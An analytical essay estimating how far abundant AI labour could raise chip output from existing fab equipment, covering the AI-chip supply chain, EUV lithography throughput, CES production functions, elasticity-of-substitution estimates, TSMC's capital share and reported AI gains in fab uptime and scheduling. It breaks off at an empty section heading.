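# Can AI labour replace equipment in chipmaking, and do fabs limit the growth of compute?

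## How AI chips are made and what has to be estimated

AI chips, or AI accelerators, are processors specialised for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Nvidia designs the best-known ones, and Google, Amazon and AMD design others. Making them requires skilled workers and physical capital (buildings, cleanrooms and machines), some of which takes years to build and install. AI systems may take over the skilled work well before anyone has built more of the machines. If AI supplied unlimited skilled labour tomorrow, how many more AI chips could the world make, and how soon?

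The effect of AI labour on chip output depends largely on where in the production chain the labour goes. The research institute Epoch AI notes in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that output scales only as fast as the slowest link. That link is the limiting stage, whose capacity sets total output at a given time. Extra output at any other stage piles up as unfinished parts.

### From design to data centre

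Nvidia's Rubin, an accelerator that began shipping in 2026, is a useful example. Nvidia's engineers start from a list of requirements and turn it into an abstract model of the circuit. They then use electronic design automation (EDA) software, sold mainly by Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, to turn the model into a physical layout. Designers also license ready-made circuit blocks from firms such as Arm. They draw the layout for a specific node, or generation of manufacturing process, using rules the factory supplies in a design kit. According to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*, designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer at companies with tens of thousands of employees. Design requires computers but no machines that take years to build.

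The finished layout goes to the fab, the factory that makes the chips, as a set of files. Mask makers then use electron beams or lasers to write the layout onto photomasks, plates that work roughly like stencils, and they etch and inspect each one. The chip analyst Dylan Patel said in a March 2026 podcast interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that a wafer at the 3 nm node needs about 70 masks.

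TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, makes Rubin's logic, the part that calculates. TSMC starts with wafers, polished discs of silicon 300 mm across. One machine deposits a thin film on the wafer. Another coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine shines a mask's pattern onto the coating. Developing removes part of the coating, and an etching machine then removes the film exposed beneath. Implanters add impurities that change how the silicon conducts, and polishers flatten the surface for the next layer. The cycle repeats through hundreds of steps, first for the transistors and then for the wiring above them. Applied Materials is among the main suppliers of this equipment.

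About 20 of the 70 patterned layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest features. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells EUV machines. In each machine, laser pulses hit droplets of tin, which give off light at a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and mirrors carry that light to the wafer. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes the light source in San Diego, and the German firm Zeiss makes the optics. The machine exposes the wafer one 26 by 33 mm field at a time, and one EUV pass is a single exposure of the whole wafer in this way.

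Grunewald and Phenicie describe wafer fabrication as almost fully automated, with tools moving wafers between steps and engineers and technicians handling oversight, maintenance and efficiency improvements. Robots would therefore have few wafer handlers to replace, and more labour in a running fab would mostly mean better diagnosis and quicker repair.

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory in other factories. They produce wafers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and stack the chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), connecting them vertically through the silicon. Patel estimates that one gigawatt of data-centre capacity built on Rubin takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM. Memory wafers therefore outnumber logic wafers by almost three to one. Memory was also the scarcest component in late 2025.

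TSMC then tests the logic wafers, cuts them into individual dies and mounts the good dies beside the HBM stacks on a thin silicon wiring layer. This mounting process, called CoWoS, is the main form of advanced packaging. Contractors such as ASE and Amkor package and test many simpler chips. Final testing includes a burn-in at extreme temperatures and voltages. In the methodology for its component estimates, Epoch AI allows one to four weeks for wafer testing and cutting and about eight more for packaging, assembly and final test.

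Packaged chips still need servers, network links, cooling, electricity and a building. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, so most accelerators end up in their data centres. A late building or power connection can leave chips idle, but it does not change how many the fabs can make.

### The terms of the estimate

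Compute flow is the computing capacity that the industry produces in a year. At the limiting stage it obeys a simple identity:

**compute flow = machines × hours in use × wafers per hour ÷ passes per wafer × good chips per wafer × performance per chip**

"Machines" means the scarcest type of machine at that stage. The same formula works for a packaging line or a memory plant, but some terms change meaning. In a memory plant, for example, "good chips" means the number of accelerators that one wafer's worth of memory can supply.

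Patel's figures fill in most of the terms for EUV. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs about 90% of the time, or roughly 7,900 hours a year, so it makes about 590,000 passes a year. At 20 passes per wafer, that is enough for about 29,600 logic wafers at 3 nm. His figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt replaces the last two terms, which gives a little over half a gigawatt of Rubin per machine per year for the 3 nm wafers alone. The count also has to include the 5 nm and memory wafers in the finished product, which need EUV passes too. They raise Patel's total from 1.1 million passes per gigawatt to about 2 million, so each machine supports closer to 0.3 gigawatts a year.

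Epoch AI's model calculates the number of good chips per wafer by multiplying the number of dies that fit on the wafer by the share that work (the die yield) and the share of those that survive packaging (the packaging yield). With illustrative numbers of 60 dies, a 70% die yield and a 95% packaging yield, a wafer gives about 40 good chips, enough for 20 accelerators if each uses two dies. Epoch AI estimates die yields of 50–85% at advanced nodes, with lower yields for larger dies, and packaging yields of 95–99% for the mature version of CoWoS.

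The terms differ in what it takes to move them.

| Term | Skilled labour, same machines | New machines | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | No | Yes | No |
| Hours in use | Yes: faster repair, less waiting | No | Slightly |
| Wafers per hour | Slightly, by tuning | Yes: faster models | Yes: for example, stronger light sources |
| Passes per wafer | Slightly, by adjusting the process | Sometimes | Yes: a redesigned process |
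| Good chips per wafer | Yes: tracing and removing defects | Sometimes | Yes: layouts that tolerate defects |
| Performance per chip | No | Usually, for a new node | Yes: new chip designs and nodes |

Research is also labour, but it has its own column because it produces new designs or processes, which a fab must test on real wafers before using them in volume production.

The terms that labour can raise on its own have limits, and some of those limits are close. If an EUV machine is already up 90% of the time, perfect maintenance would add 11% to its uptime. Raising die yield from 70% to 100% would produce 43% more working chips. Because the terms multiply, the two improvements together would raise output by a factor of about 1.6, and further repair work or defect analysis could not raise it more. The possible gain in "hours in use" is probably larger than 11%, since a machine can be up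 but idle for lack of wafers. Economists would say that a fab like this has a low elasticity of substitution, σ, between labour and equipment. The number of machines and the performance of each chip have no nearby limit, but both take longer to change.

The effect of a yield gain depends as much on which production step improves as on the size of the gain. If memory is short, a higher yield of logic dies only gives TSMC extra dies with no memory to package with them. Higher packaging yield helps whether logic or memory is short, because each failed package wastes the logic and memory inside it.

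### Flow and stock

Compute stock is the capacity installed at a given time. When people say that "compute" is growing, they may mean the stock or the flow, which can grow at very different rates.

A one-off increase in fab output raises the growth rate of the stock of accelerators, but the rate then starts falling again. Suppose the world has 10 million accelerators and fabs add 10 million a year, with no change in quality and no retirements. The stock grows by 100% in the first year, 50% in the second, 33% in the third and 10% in the tenth, even though output is constant. Now suppose AI labour raises output to 15 million a year at the start of the fourth year, when the stock is 40 million. The stock grows by 37.5% that year instead of 25%, then by 27% the next year and 21% the year after.

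The number of chips in use also depends on how soon old ones are retired. If every chip lasted exactly five years, steady production of 10 million a year would keep 50 million in use. The true lifetime is disputed. Patel says the investor Michael Burry argues for three years or less, but Patel himself argues that shortages lengthen it, because when buyers cannot get enough new chips, an old one is worth whatever useful work it can still do. He reports AI companies leasing the H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, for as much as $2.40 an hour in 2026, compared with a cost of about $1.40.

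Epoch AI finds that the actual flow, measured as computing capacity added each quarter, has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, after roughly 6× in 2023. Larger volumes and better chips both contribute to this growth. Another Epoch AI estimate is that the stock tripled in 2025, while newly installed compute was 2.7 times the 2024 figure. When the flow grows 2.5× a year, the latest two years of production make up about 84% of everything ever made, so the stock grows at almost the same rate as the flow. The two rates diverge if growth in the flow slows, as it would under a limit on equipment.

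At the trend of 2.5× a year, a one-off gain of 50% in output is worth a little over five months of ordinary growth. To speed up the growth of compute for long, AI labour would have to keep raising output faster than the industry already does.

### Two kinds of labour, three horizons

Cognitive AI labour is work that needs no body, such as chip design, process research, scheduling and defect analysis. Physical AI labour uses robots to repair machines, pour concrete, fit pipes and assemble equipment. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) draw a similar line between "chip technology", the research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and "chip production", in which robots build and run the factories and mine the raw materials. They expect the cognitive work to be automated first, because robotics has progressed slowly and production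 involves a much wider range of tasks. But they also see obstacles to automating the cognitive work, because much chipmaking knowledge passes from master to apprentice outside the AI companies, and hardware experiments have to be done physically.

Their division does not match the identity exactly. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that cognitive labour can raise quantity as well as quality, because a process improvement may let the same fabs print more chips. And with "unlimited skilled labour" but no robots, people would still have to do every repair and installation, though AI could direct them. Anyone making an estimate should therefore state which kind of labour they assume.

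An estimate of AI labour's effect should also include how long the labour has had to work. For the first year or so, the equipment is close to fixed. AI labour can work on yield and the hours the equipment is in use, make small gains in its speed and the number of passes each wafer needs, and improve chip designs that suit the existing process. Epoch AI assumes that a logic wafer leaves the fab about ten weeks before the sale of the accelerator that contains it, so a better yield takes at least that long to reach customers. A new design takes longer. Davidson and colleagues think that a fab could begin printing one within weeks, but that printing as many chips as already exist would take about a year, on the rough assumption that the number of AI chips doubles every 12 months.

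Over about one to five years, new machines and new fabs can add to output. A fab takes years to build. An EUV machine is assembled in the Netherlands, taken apart and shipped on several aircraft, then reassembled and tested at the customer's site, which Patel says takes many months. Robots and better planning might shorten this work, but the number of machines available over this period still depends mainly on how many ASML and the other toolmakers can produce with their present plants and suppliers.

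Beyond that, the industry that makes the machines can itself expand, using labour and other equipment, so the supply of equipment is no longer fixed. How quickly this could happen is perhaps the hardest part of the question. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on EUV optics, all highly specialised, and says that ASML's supply chain has more than ten thousand suppliers. Abundant AI labour would directly address a shortage of skill at those firms, but if they are short of precision tools and testing time, equipment is still the limit, one step further up the supply chain. Patel adds that most of these companies have not tried to expand very fast because they do not believe the forecasts of AI demand.

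## Choosing a production function for a chip fab

A production function is a formula for the output that given amounts of inputs can produce. No fab has ever had unlimited skilled labour, so estimating what its existing machines could make with it requires extrapolation, and the estimate depends heavily on the formula. Economists mostly choose among three formulas, each with two inputs, physical capital K and labour L. The three differ in σ, the elasticity of substitution. If labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to capital, a cost-minimising firm will use about σ% more labour per unit of capital.

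### Fixed proportions, Cobb–Douglas and CES

A Leontief function assumes fixed proportions, so the elasticity of substitution, σ, is zero. Every machine needs a set crew, and output is limited by whichever input runs short. Suppose a fab has 100 machines and each needs two technicians. With 160 technicians it can run 80 machines, so AI labour that did the work of the missing 40 would raise output by 25%. If the fab already had 200 technicians, more labour would not raise output.

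In the Cobb–Douglas function, σ is 1 and output is proportional to K^π × L^(1−π). The exponent π is the capital share, the fraction of combined capital and labour income that goes to capital. If π is 0.8, then 1% more labour always raises output by about 0.2%, however much labour the fab already has. A thousand times the labour gives about 4 times the output, and a million times gives about 16. Output can therefore grow without limit as labour is added, which is hard to believe of a fab whose EUV machines can expose only a limited number of wafers an hour, no matter who looks after them.

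The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function allows σ to take any fixed value and includes the other two as special cases. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, give its normalised form, which measures everything relative to a starting point. Without the terms for technical progress, it is:

**Y/Y₀ = [π(K/K₀)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−π)(L/L₀)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))**

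Y₀, K₀ and L₀ are today's output, capital and labour, and π is today's capital share. With fixed equipment, K/K₀ equals 1 and the first term in the square brackets is simply π. If σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the labour term shrinks as labour grows. With unlimited labour it vanishes, which leaves:

**maximum output ÷ today's output = π^(−σ/(1−σ))**

The formula is easiest to follow when σ = 0.5. The exponents become −1, and output relative to today is 1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2/x), where x is labour as a multiple of today's level. This is like each wafer spending 80% of its time waiting for machines and 20% waiting for people. Unlimited labour removes the wait for people, so output rises to 1/0.8, or 1.25, times today's level.

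The following table gives output relative to today's, with a capital share of 0.8 and the same machines throughout.

| σ | 2× labour | 10× labour | 1,000× labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (machines already limiting) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 1.14 | 1.44 | 2.05 | 2.44 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 1.15 | 1.58 | 3.98 | No ceiling |

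At σ = 0.3, the first doubling of labour produces more than three-quarters of the possible gain in output, so a forecast that uses a value this low depends little on how much AI labour there will be. At σ = 0.8, the amount of labour still matters, because even a thousandfold increase leaves output well below its ceiling. Above 1, the CES function implies that enough workers could make chips without machines, which rules out such values for a fab.

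### The capital share in a chipmaker's accounts

So far 0.8 is only a round number, but we can compute a share for TSMC, the company that matters most, from its *2025Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements*. Its revenue in 2025 was NT$3,809 billion. It charged NT$680 billion for depreciation, the accounting cost of wear and ageing in its buildings and machines, and spent NT$396 billion on employees. Operating profit was NT$1,936 billion. Nearly all of the remaining NT$797 billion went on materials, electricity, outside services and other purchases.

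The capital share depends on how we assign profit and which employees we include. The table below shows five ways of computing it and the ceiling on output each one implies at three values of σ.

| Capital income | Labour income | Capital share | Ceiling, σ = 0.3 | Ceiling, σ = 0.5 | Ceiling, σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | All staff | 63% | 1.22 | 1.58 | 6.3 |
| Depreciation | Production staff | 73% | 1.14 | 1.37 | 3.5 |
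| Depreciation and a 10% return | Production staff | 81% | 1.10 | 1.24 | 2.4 |
| Depreciation and all operating profit | All staff | 87% | 1.06 | 1.15 | 1.8 |
| Depreciation and all operating profit | Production staff | 92% | 1.04 | 1.09 | 1.4 |

Depreciation alone understates the cost of capital, because investors also want a return on the money tied up in machines. TSMC's property, plant and equipment averaged about NT$3,460 billion over the year, based on opening and closing balances, so an assumed 10% return would be about NT$346 billion. Operating profit was more than five times that. Some of the excess presumably comes from past research and having few rivals rather than from the machines.

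But some of the profit may well be due to the machines. At the end of 2025, TSMC held NT$190 billion that customers had paid to retain capacity. When customers queue for capacity, one more machine earns far more than its depreciation. π should include this scarcity value, because it is meant to capture what additional capital would contribute. However, we cannot use the accounts to separate scarcity value from ordinary market power.

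Counting research staff as labour, by contrast, lowers the capital share and raises the ceiling. TSMC divides its employee costs into NT$236 billion for production and NT$161 billion for everyone else, including researchers, managers and sales staff. If the machines and process are fixed, researchers can contribute little and it makes sense to leave them out. Over several years, their work changes the process, which is a reason to include them.

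Purchased materials are a third input, and TSMC spends more on purchases than it charges for depreciation. Leaving them out is reasonable if a fab can buy more wafers, gases and chemicals as needed. If their supply were fixed too, they would be counted with the machines, and this combined non-labour input would make up 79% of TSMC's operating costs. Some of these purchases, such as maintenance by outside contractors, are probably labour.

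The share also changes for reasons unrelated to technology. Measured as depreciation against the cost of all staff, it fell from 68% in 2024 to 63% in 2025, although the machines were no less necessary. TSMC's employee costs rose by 31%, partly because profit-sharing bonuses grew from NT$70 billion to NT$103 billion, while depreciation rose by only 4%. Only the three rows that count just production staff are relevant to a question about existing machines. They range from 73% to 92%, and 0.8 is a fair working value.

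### Estimates of σ

The largest source of plant-level evidence is the US Census of Manufactures, which covers more than 180,000 plants every five years. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, used it to compare plants in the same industry across local labour markets. They assumed that plants everywhere pay about the same for machines, while wages vary from place to place. If σ were 0.4, a plant facing wages 10% higher would use about 4% more capital per worker. Its capital costs would fall by about 6% relative to its wage bill, because each worker costs more.

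High local wages could also reflect unusually skilled workers or productive plants, which would push the estimate towards 1. To guard against this, Oberfield and Raval also used wage differences caused by climate and terrain, since people accept lower pay to live somewhere pleasant, and by conditions in other local industries. Across years and methods, σ for a typical plant was roughly 0.3 to 0.5. These are long-run estimates, because local wage gaps last for decades and plants have had time to adapt their equipment to them.

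For US manufacturing as a whole, they put the long-run σ higher, at 0.5 to 0.7. When wages rise, customers also shift orders from labour-intensive plants to capital-intensive ones, so the sector substitutes capital for labour more than a single plant does. The overall σ is a weighted average of the plant-level σ and a measure of how strongly orders shift between plants. If the plant-level σ is 0.4, the measure of order shifts is 2.9 and its weight is 0.1, the overall σ is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 2.9 = 0.65. The 2.9 and the 0.1 are close to their averages across industries in 1987.

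The plant-level figure seems the better guide for advanced chips. Abundant labour would favour labour-intensive plants, but TSMC has no labour-intensive rival with idle EUV machines that could take its orders.

Neither this study nor its appendix gives a σ for semiconductor fabs alone. The closest figures are in *Web Appendix for Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2020). For electrical machinery, an industry group that includes chipmaking, the estimates are 0.42 to 0.52 between 1987 and 1997. For computers and electronics, the equivalent group in the newer classification, they are 0.44 to 0.50 between 1997 and 2007. Estimates for electrical machinery reach 0.63 with other wage data and methods. These are long-run values for thousands of plants, most of which have little in common with a modern fab.

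Gechert and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates of σ from 121 studies and found an average of 0.9, close enough to 1 to make Cobb–Douglas look reasonable. But they also found strong signs of selective publication. A negative σ makes no economic sense, so researchers tend to discard negative results, while equally mistaken high results look plausible and get published. Gechert and colleagues also counted 30 estimates just above the usual threshold for statistical significance and only 9 just below it.

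Without such selection, imprecise estimates should be no higher on average than precise ones. In the published studies they are higher, so Gechert and colleagues extrapolate to a perfectly precise estimate, which lowers the average to 0.5. Giving more weight to better methods lowers it to 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.6. Comparing industries instead of countries and using information on the cost of capital instead of wages alone are together enough to lower the average from 0.5 to 0.3. They concede that "best practice" is partly a matter of taste, but even their less demanding versions exclude 1.

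The 0.3 is a long-run estimate. The corresponding short-run estimate is −0.11 (interval −0.38 to 0.15), which is effectively zero. Oberfield and Raval also followed individual plants over time and found 0.21 in the short run and 0.34 in the long run.

The table below converts these estimates into ceilings for a fab with a capital share of 0.8.

| Source and method | σ | Horizon | Ceiling on output |
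|---|---|---|---|
| Gechert and colleagues, short-run version | About 0 | Short run | 1.00 |
| Oberfield and Raval, same plants over time | 0.21 | Short run | 1.06 |
| Oberfield and Raval, same plants over time | 0.34 | Long run | 1.12 |
| Gechert and colleagues, best practice | 0.3 | Long run | 1.10 |
| Oberfield and Raval, plants in different places | 0.3–0.5 | Long run | 1.10–1.25 |
| Oberfield and Raval, electrical machinery | 0.42–0.52 | Long run | 1.18–1.27 |
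| Oberfield and Raval, US manufacturing | 0.5–0.7 | Long run | 1.25–1.68 |

In these studies, "long run" means that a plant has had time to buy different machines, so the long-run values probably overstate what AI labour alone could do with a fab's existing machines, even after the first year. The short-run values may not suit the first year either, because a plant may keep the same mix of workers and machines for five years when change is costly or managers are slow, whether or not extra workers could get more output from the same machines. Taken at face value, the estimates suggest a gain of between zero and 25%.

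### Extrapolating to a thousandfold increase

Wages differ between American towns by far less than a factor of a thousand, and the competing functions give similar results over the range the data cover. Doubling labour raises output by 8% at σ = 0.3 and by 15% under Cobb–Douglas. With a thousand times the labour, the gains are 10% and 298%, so almost all of the difference between the functions arises under conditions that nobody has observed.

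There is also evidence that σ varies even within the observed range. In their appendix, Oberfield and Raval let σ vary with a plant's spending on capital relative to labour. They found values close to zero for the most labour-heavy plants, a peak near the middle and a slight decline among the most capital-heavy. AI labour would push a fab towards the labour-heavy end. If the same pattern held for fabs, the CES ceilings would be too high, though a clothing factory with many workers is a poor proxy for a fab with many AI engineers.

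If σ never exceeds 1 as labour increases, the gain in output cannot exceed the Cobb–Douglas figure, even if σ varies. This is because whenever σ is below 1, labour's share of income falls as labour becomes more plentiful, and each further 1% of labour adds a smaller percentage to output than the last. With a capital share of 0.8 and constant returns to scale, a thousand times the labour gives at most 4 times the output from the same machines. A reader who distrusts the estimates of σ can therefore conclude only that the gain lies between nothing and a factor of 4, which is too wide a range to be much use.

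### When better labour changes the technique

AI engineers might find a different way to make the chip, as well as doing more of the work ordinary engineers do. The full CES formula can represent both, because it multiplies each input by an efficiency term, A_L for labour and A_K for capital. More capable workers raise A_L, which has the same effect as adding workers and is limited by the same ceiling on output. A discovery that lets each machine produce more raises A_K, which raises the ceiling in proportion.

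Suppose EUV machines limit output, and process researchers cut EUV passes per wafer from 20 to 15. The same machines could then process a third more wafers. At σ = 0.3, the ceiling would rise from 1.10 to about 1.47. So the objection is correct, but the gain belongs in a separate estimate of A_K and doesn't change σ. A forecaster who raises σ to allow for new techniques, and also raises output per machine to allow for them, counts the same gain twice.

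Oberfield and Raval consider the related possibility that a change in wages redirects research towards labour or capital. In their model, if σ is below 1 with today's technology, it moves closer to 1 once research has responded, but never exceeds it. This gives some support to treating Cobb–Douglas as an upper limit. However, σ only describes how innovation tilts between labour and capital. It doesn't limit the total amount of innovation, which is what abundant AI researchers would be most likely to change.

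Oberfield and Raval cite an older argument for a high σ. In 1955 the economist Hendrik Houthakker showed that an economy made up entirely of fixed-proportion plants can behave as a whole like Cobb–Douglas. The economy can switch between plants, so when labour becomes cheaper, it starts using equipment that previously needed too much labour to be worth running. The result requires that plants differ in efficiency in a particular way and that other kinds of plant can make the same product. Old chipmaking equipment may well be worth reviving when labour is cheap, but it cannot make a 3 nm processor.

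### What a small cost share means

Labour accounts for about a fifth of TSMC's operating costs, but a small cost share does not mean that labour can't be limiting chip production. An input with a small cost share can be essential, even when there is already enough of it. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3 and a labour share of 20%, doubling the workforce adds 8% to output, but halving it cuts output by 22%, and losing nine-tenths of it cuts output by 80%.

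Under Cobb–Douglas the cost share is even less informative, because it stays at 20% however scarce or plentiful labour becomes. Suppose labour multiplies by a thousand and the industry keeps investing until it has as many machines per unit of output as before. Output then eventually rises a thousandfold too. The fourfold limit applies only while the number of machines is fixed. Labour could therefore be what limits growth over decades despite its low cost share, particularly since much of the price of a machine is the wages of the people who built it.

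Labour's cost share is still a sound guide to the effect of small changes in labour when equipment is fixed. If TSMC pays workers roughly what they add, 1% more labour should raise output by about 0.2%. That assumption about pay is least likely to hold for rare specialists. An engineer's salary may reflect what they could earn elsewhere, while a week's delay in solving a yield problem costs the fab many times as much. AI that could do only that engineer's work might add more than the wage bill suggests, though machine capacity would still limit the fab's output.

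### The same function in AI research

Forecasters have argued over using CES for a related problem. AI research needs both researchers and computing power for experiments, so it might soon hit a ceiling if AI systems supplied unlimited researchers while the stock of computers stayed fixed. Under CES, with σ = 0.5 and half of all spending going on compute, research could at most double in speed.

Sceptics of this use of CES point out that laboratories have increased their compute per researcher by many orders of magnitude. At σ = 0.5, every thousandfold increase should have cut the ratio of compute spending to wages by a factor of 1,000. Laboratories still spend heavily on both, which suggests that σ is close to 1 or that the function is wrong.

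Defenders of a low σ reply that the price of compute has fallen steeply over the same period, so a large rise in compute per researcher does not by itself show that σ is high. If compute becomes a thousand times cheaper relative to wages, laboratories should use about 32 times as much compute per researcher at σ = 0.5 and a thousand times as much at σ = 1. The test is therefore how much compute per researcher rose for a given fall in its relative price. Defenders can also argue that better software has made each researcher more productive, so effective labour has grown faster than headcount. That may be true, but a low σ can fit almost any history if they have enough freedom to adjust effective labour.

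Oberfield and Raval cite a 1978 proof by Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez that nobody can estimate σ from data over time on inputs, output and how much each input adds to output without assuming something about which input technical progress favours. Oberfield and Raval therefore compared plants in different places at the same time. No comparable data exist for AI laboratories facing different prices for compute, so the argument about research is likely to stay unresolved.

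Engineers can count a fab's idle machine hours and failed chips, which provides a physical check on the elasticity of substitution, σ. At a capital share of 0.8, the 1.6-fold gain calculated earlier for perfect uptime and yield corresponds to σ of about 0.68, well above the 0.3 to 0.5 that Oberfield and Raval found for a typical plant.

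## Estimating how much more a fab could produce with its present machines

The published values of σ imply that unlimited labour would add between nothing and 25% to the output of a fab's existing machines, but none of those values comes from an advanced fab. An engineer would instead list the ways in which a fab loses output and ask how much of each loss better labour could recover. At the limiting machine, the type whose capacity sets the output of the whole fab, the losses multiply:

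**good output = maximum output × time up × time busy × speed × product share × yield**

Every term after the first is a fraction. "Time up" is the share of the year in which the machine is fit to run, and "time busy" is the share of that time it spends on wafers. "Speed" is how fast its recipes run relative to the fastest ones that still give good chips. "Product share" is the part of its work that goes into wafers for sale, rather than test wafers and repeats of failed steps. None of these fractions can exceed 100%, so perfect maintenance adds at most 11% to the output of a machine that is already up 90% of the time.

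### The people in an automated fab

In an advanced fab, overhead vehicles carry sealed boxes of wafers between machines, and software chooses where each box goes. TSMC's transport system connects several fabs, according to the company's web page *Intelligent operations*. TSMC already uses AI for tasks including dispatching, equipment tuning, process control, diagnosis, maintenance and inspection, according to its *2024 Annual Report*. A Micron talk at the SEMICON Taiwan exhibition covered software agents that adjust a fab's scheduling settings on their own. More capable AI would therefore be introduced into fabs that have already made some of the gains AI can bring.

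Technicians clean and repair the machines and replace worn parts. Equipment engineers work out why a machine failed, process engineers adjust the recipe for each step, and yield engineers trace failed chips to a cause. Planners decide which products to start and maintain the rules for sending wafers to machines. Nearly all of this work is cognitive, except for what the technicians do.

A single repair usually needs both cognitive and physical labour. Someone has to identify the fault, find a replacement part, open the machine, fit the part, restore the vacuum, run test wafers and decide whether the results are good enough to resume production. Cognitive AI could order the replacement before the old part fails, diagnose the fault in minutes and judge the test results at once. A technician or robot would still have to fit the part, and the chamber would take as long as before to cool down and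 pump out.

### Downtime

The consultancy BCG found that in many process areas, machines in leading fabs had at least 10% more uptime than those in lagging fabs. For lithography at mature nodes, the gap was above 20%. BCG blames poor maintenance schedules, badly managed spare parts and a lack of standard procedures. It does not say how many fabs it compared or give their actual uptimes, and it sells advice on closing such gaps.

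If the leader's lithography machines are available 90% of the time, a 20% gap means the laggard's are available 75% of the time, or 70% if BCG means percentage points. Catching up would then add 20–29% to the laggard's lithography capacity. Ordinary engineers at the leading fabs have already shown how to do this, so AI that spread their methods could plausibly close much of the gap. But this would not add capacity at the leading fabs, which already use these methods and make nearly all the AI chips.

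Micron, which sells memory chips and not AI for fabs, provides better evidence on gains over time. *Breaking ground* (Techgoondu, 2023) gives Micron's internal figures for 2016 to 2020, which include a 4% improvement in machine availability, 22% less product waste and 50% faster resolution of quality problems. *The Role of AI in Manufacturing* (Chavet, 2023), a set of Micron slides, places the availability gain in Singapore and an 18% gain in labour productivity in Taiwan, so the results don't all describe one factory. Micron had no comparison group either, so some of the improvement may have come from other changes during those four years.

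McKinsey, another consultancy, estimates a similar effect. Its article *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI* reports that automatic checks after a failure cut downtime by 30%, or about 15 hours per failure, which implies that the average failure stops a machine for about 50 hours. For a machine that is down 10% of the time, a 30% cut in downtime would raise uptime from 90% to 93%, and output by 3.3%. That is consistent with McKinsey's figure of a 3–5% gain in equipment throughput from shop-floor AI in general, but McKinsey describes no trial behind the 30% or the 3–5%. It also expects language models to free up to 20% of technicians' time, which would raise output only if machines now wait for technicians.

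Porsche Consulting's *From Hype to Impact*, written with the industry association SEMI and several software and equipment suppliers, gives the most optimistic forecast. Its summary says AI will raise yield and uptime "by up to 20%". A machine already up 90% of the time can't gain 20%, because it would have to run for 108% of the year. The introduction gives different numbers, including up to 30% for yield, which the report later attributes to a blog post by Averroes, a seller of inspection software. The report also cites the equipment maker Applied Materials for the claim that predictive maintenance cuts unplanned downtime by up to 40%. If half of a machine's 10% downtime is unplanned, that would add about 2% to output.

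### Idle machines and scheduling

A working machine may stand idle because wafers are held up at an earlier step, or because the waiting wafers need a recipe that engineers have approved only on the machine next to it. Better planning can reduce both problems. BCG describes a group of etching machines that lost 5% of its utilisation, and more than 50,000 wafers a year, because it was poorly configured.

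Fab managers leave some idle time on purpose. A standard approximation in queueing theory, due to the mathematician John Kingman, gives the average wait at a machine:

**wait ≈ variability × u/(1 − u) × processing time**

Here u is the fraction of available time that the machine is busy. The middle factor is 5.7 when a machine is busy 85% of the time and 19 at 95%, so queues grow very long as the machine nears full use. AI labour could reduce variability by preventing surprise breakdowns and smoothing the flow of wafers. If it halved variability, the machine could be busy 92% of the time instead of 85% and produce 8% more, with the same average wait. The approximation is only a rough guide because its assumptions often fail in fabs, where wafers return to the same machines many times, as Rahman, McCreadie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index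 (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing*.

The largest reported gain from AI scheduling in a working fab comes from Seagate, which makes hard drives. Flexciton, which sold Seagate the software, wrote in its chapter of the Porsche Consulting report that throughput for the whole fab rose by 6.7–8.6%. In a pilot at an unnamed American chipmaker, machine utilisation rose by 2.5% and lot moves by 4.5%. A lot move is one batch of wafers completing one step, so more moves in one area don't necessarily mean more finished wafers. The chapter does not describe how Flexciton separated the effect of its software from other changes.

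Infineon, a German chipmaker, found a much smaller gain. In *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs*, Stöckermann, Südfeld and colleagues (2025) trained AI to choose which lot each machine processes next and tested it in simulations. On two public models, the AI raised throughput by single-digit percentages. On a model built from real data, with over 1,000 machines and at least ten times as many products as the larger public model, the best gain was 1%.

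The difference is probably due largely to the rules the AI had to beat. Stöckermann and colleagues say that experts had tuned separate rules for each group of machines in the real fab, which made those rules the hardest to improve on. Real fabs also limit many processes to particular machines, which leaves the scheduler fewer choices. A more capable AI might still do better, since this one controlled only selected machines and could not change the fab's restrictions. But a 1% result against well-tuned rules is more relevant to TSMC than an 8% result from a supplier whose customer was replacing an older system.

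Many published gains are reductions in cycle time, the time a wafer takes to pass through the fab, and a shorter cycle time does not by itself raise output. Suppose a fab finishes 10,000 wafers a week and each wafer takes 16 weeks, so the fab holds 160,000 unfinished wafers. If better scheduling cuts the cycle time to 14 weeks and the fab keeps starting wafers at the same rate, it will finish an extra 20,000 wafers during the change and then return to 10,000 a week. Porsche Consulting's headline figure of 24% for Seagate is a cut in cycle time at key groups of machines, so it is weak evidence of any change in the fab's long-run output.

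### Slow recipes, test wafers and rework

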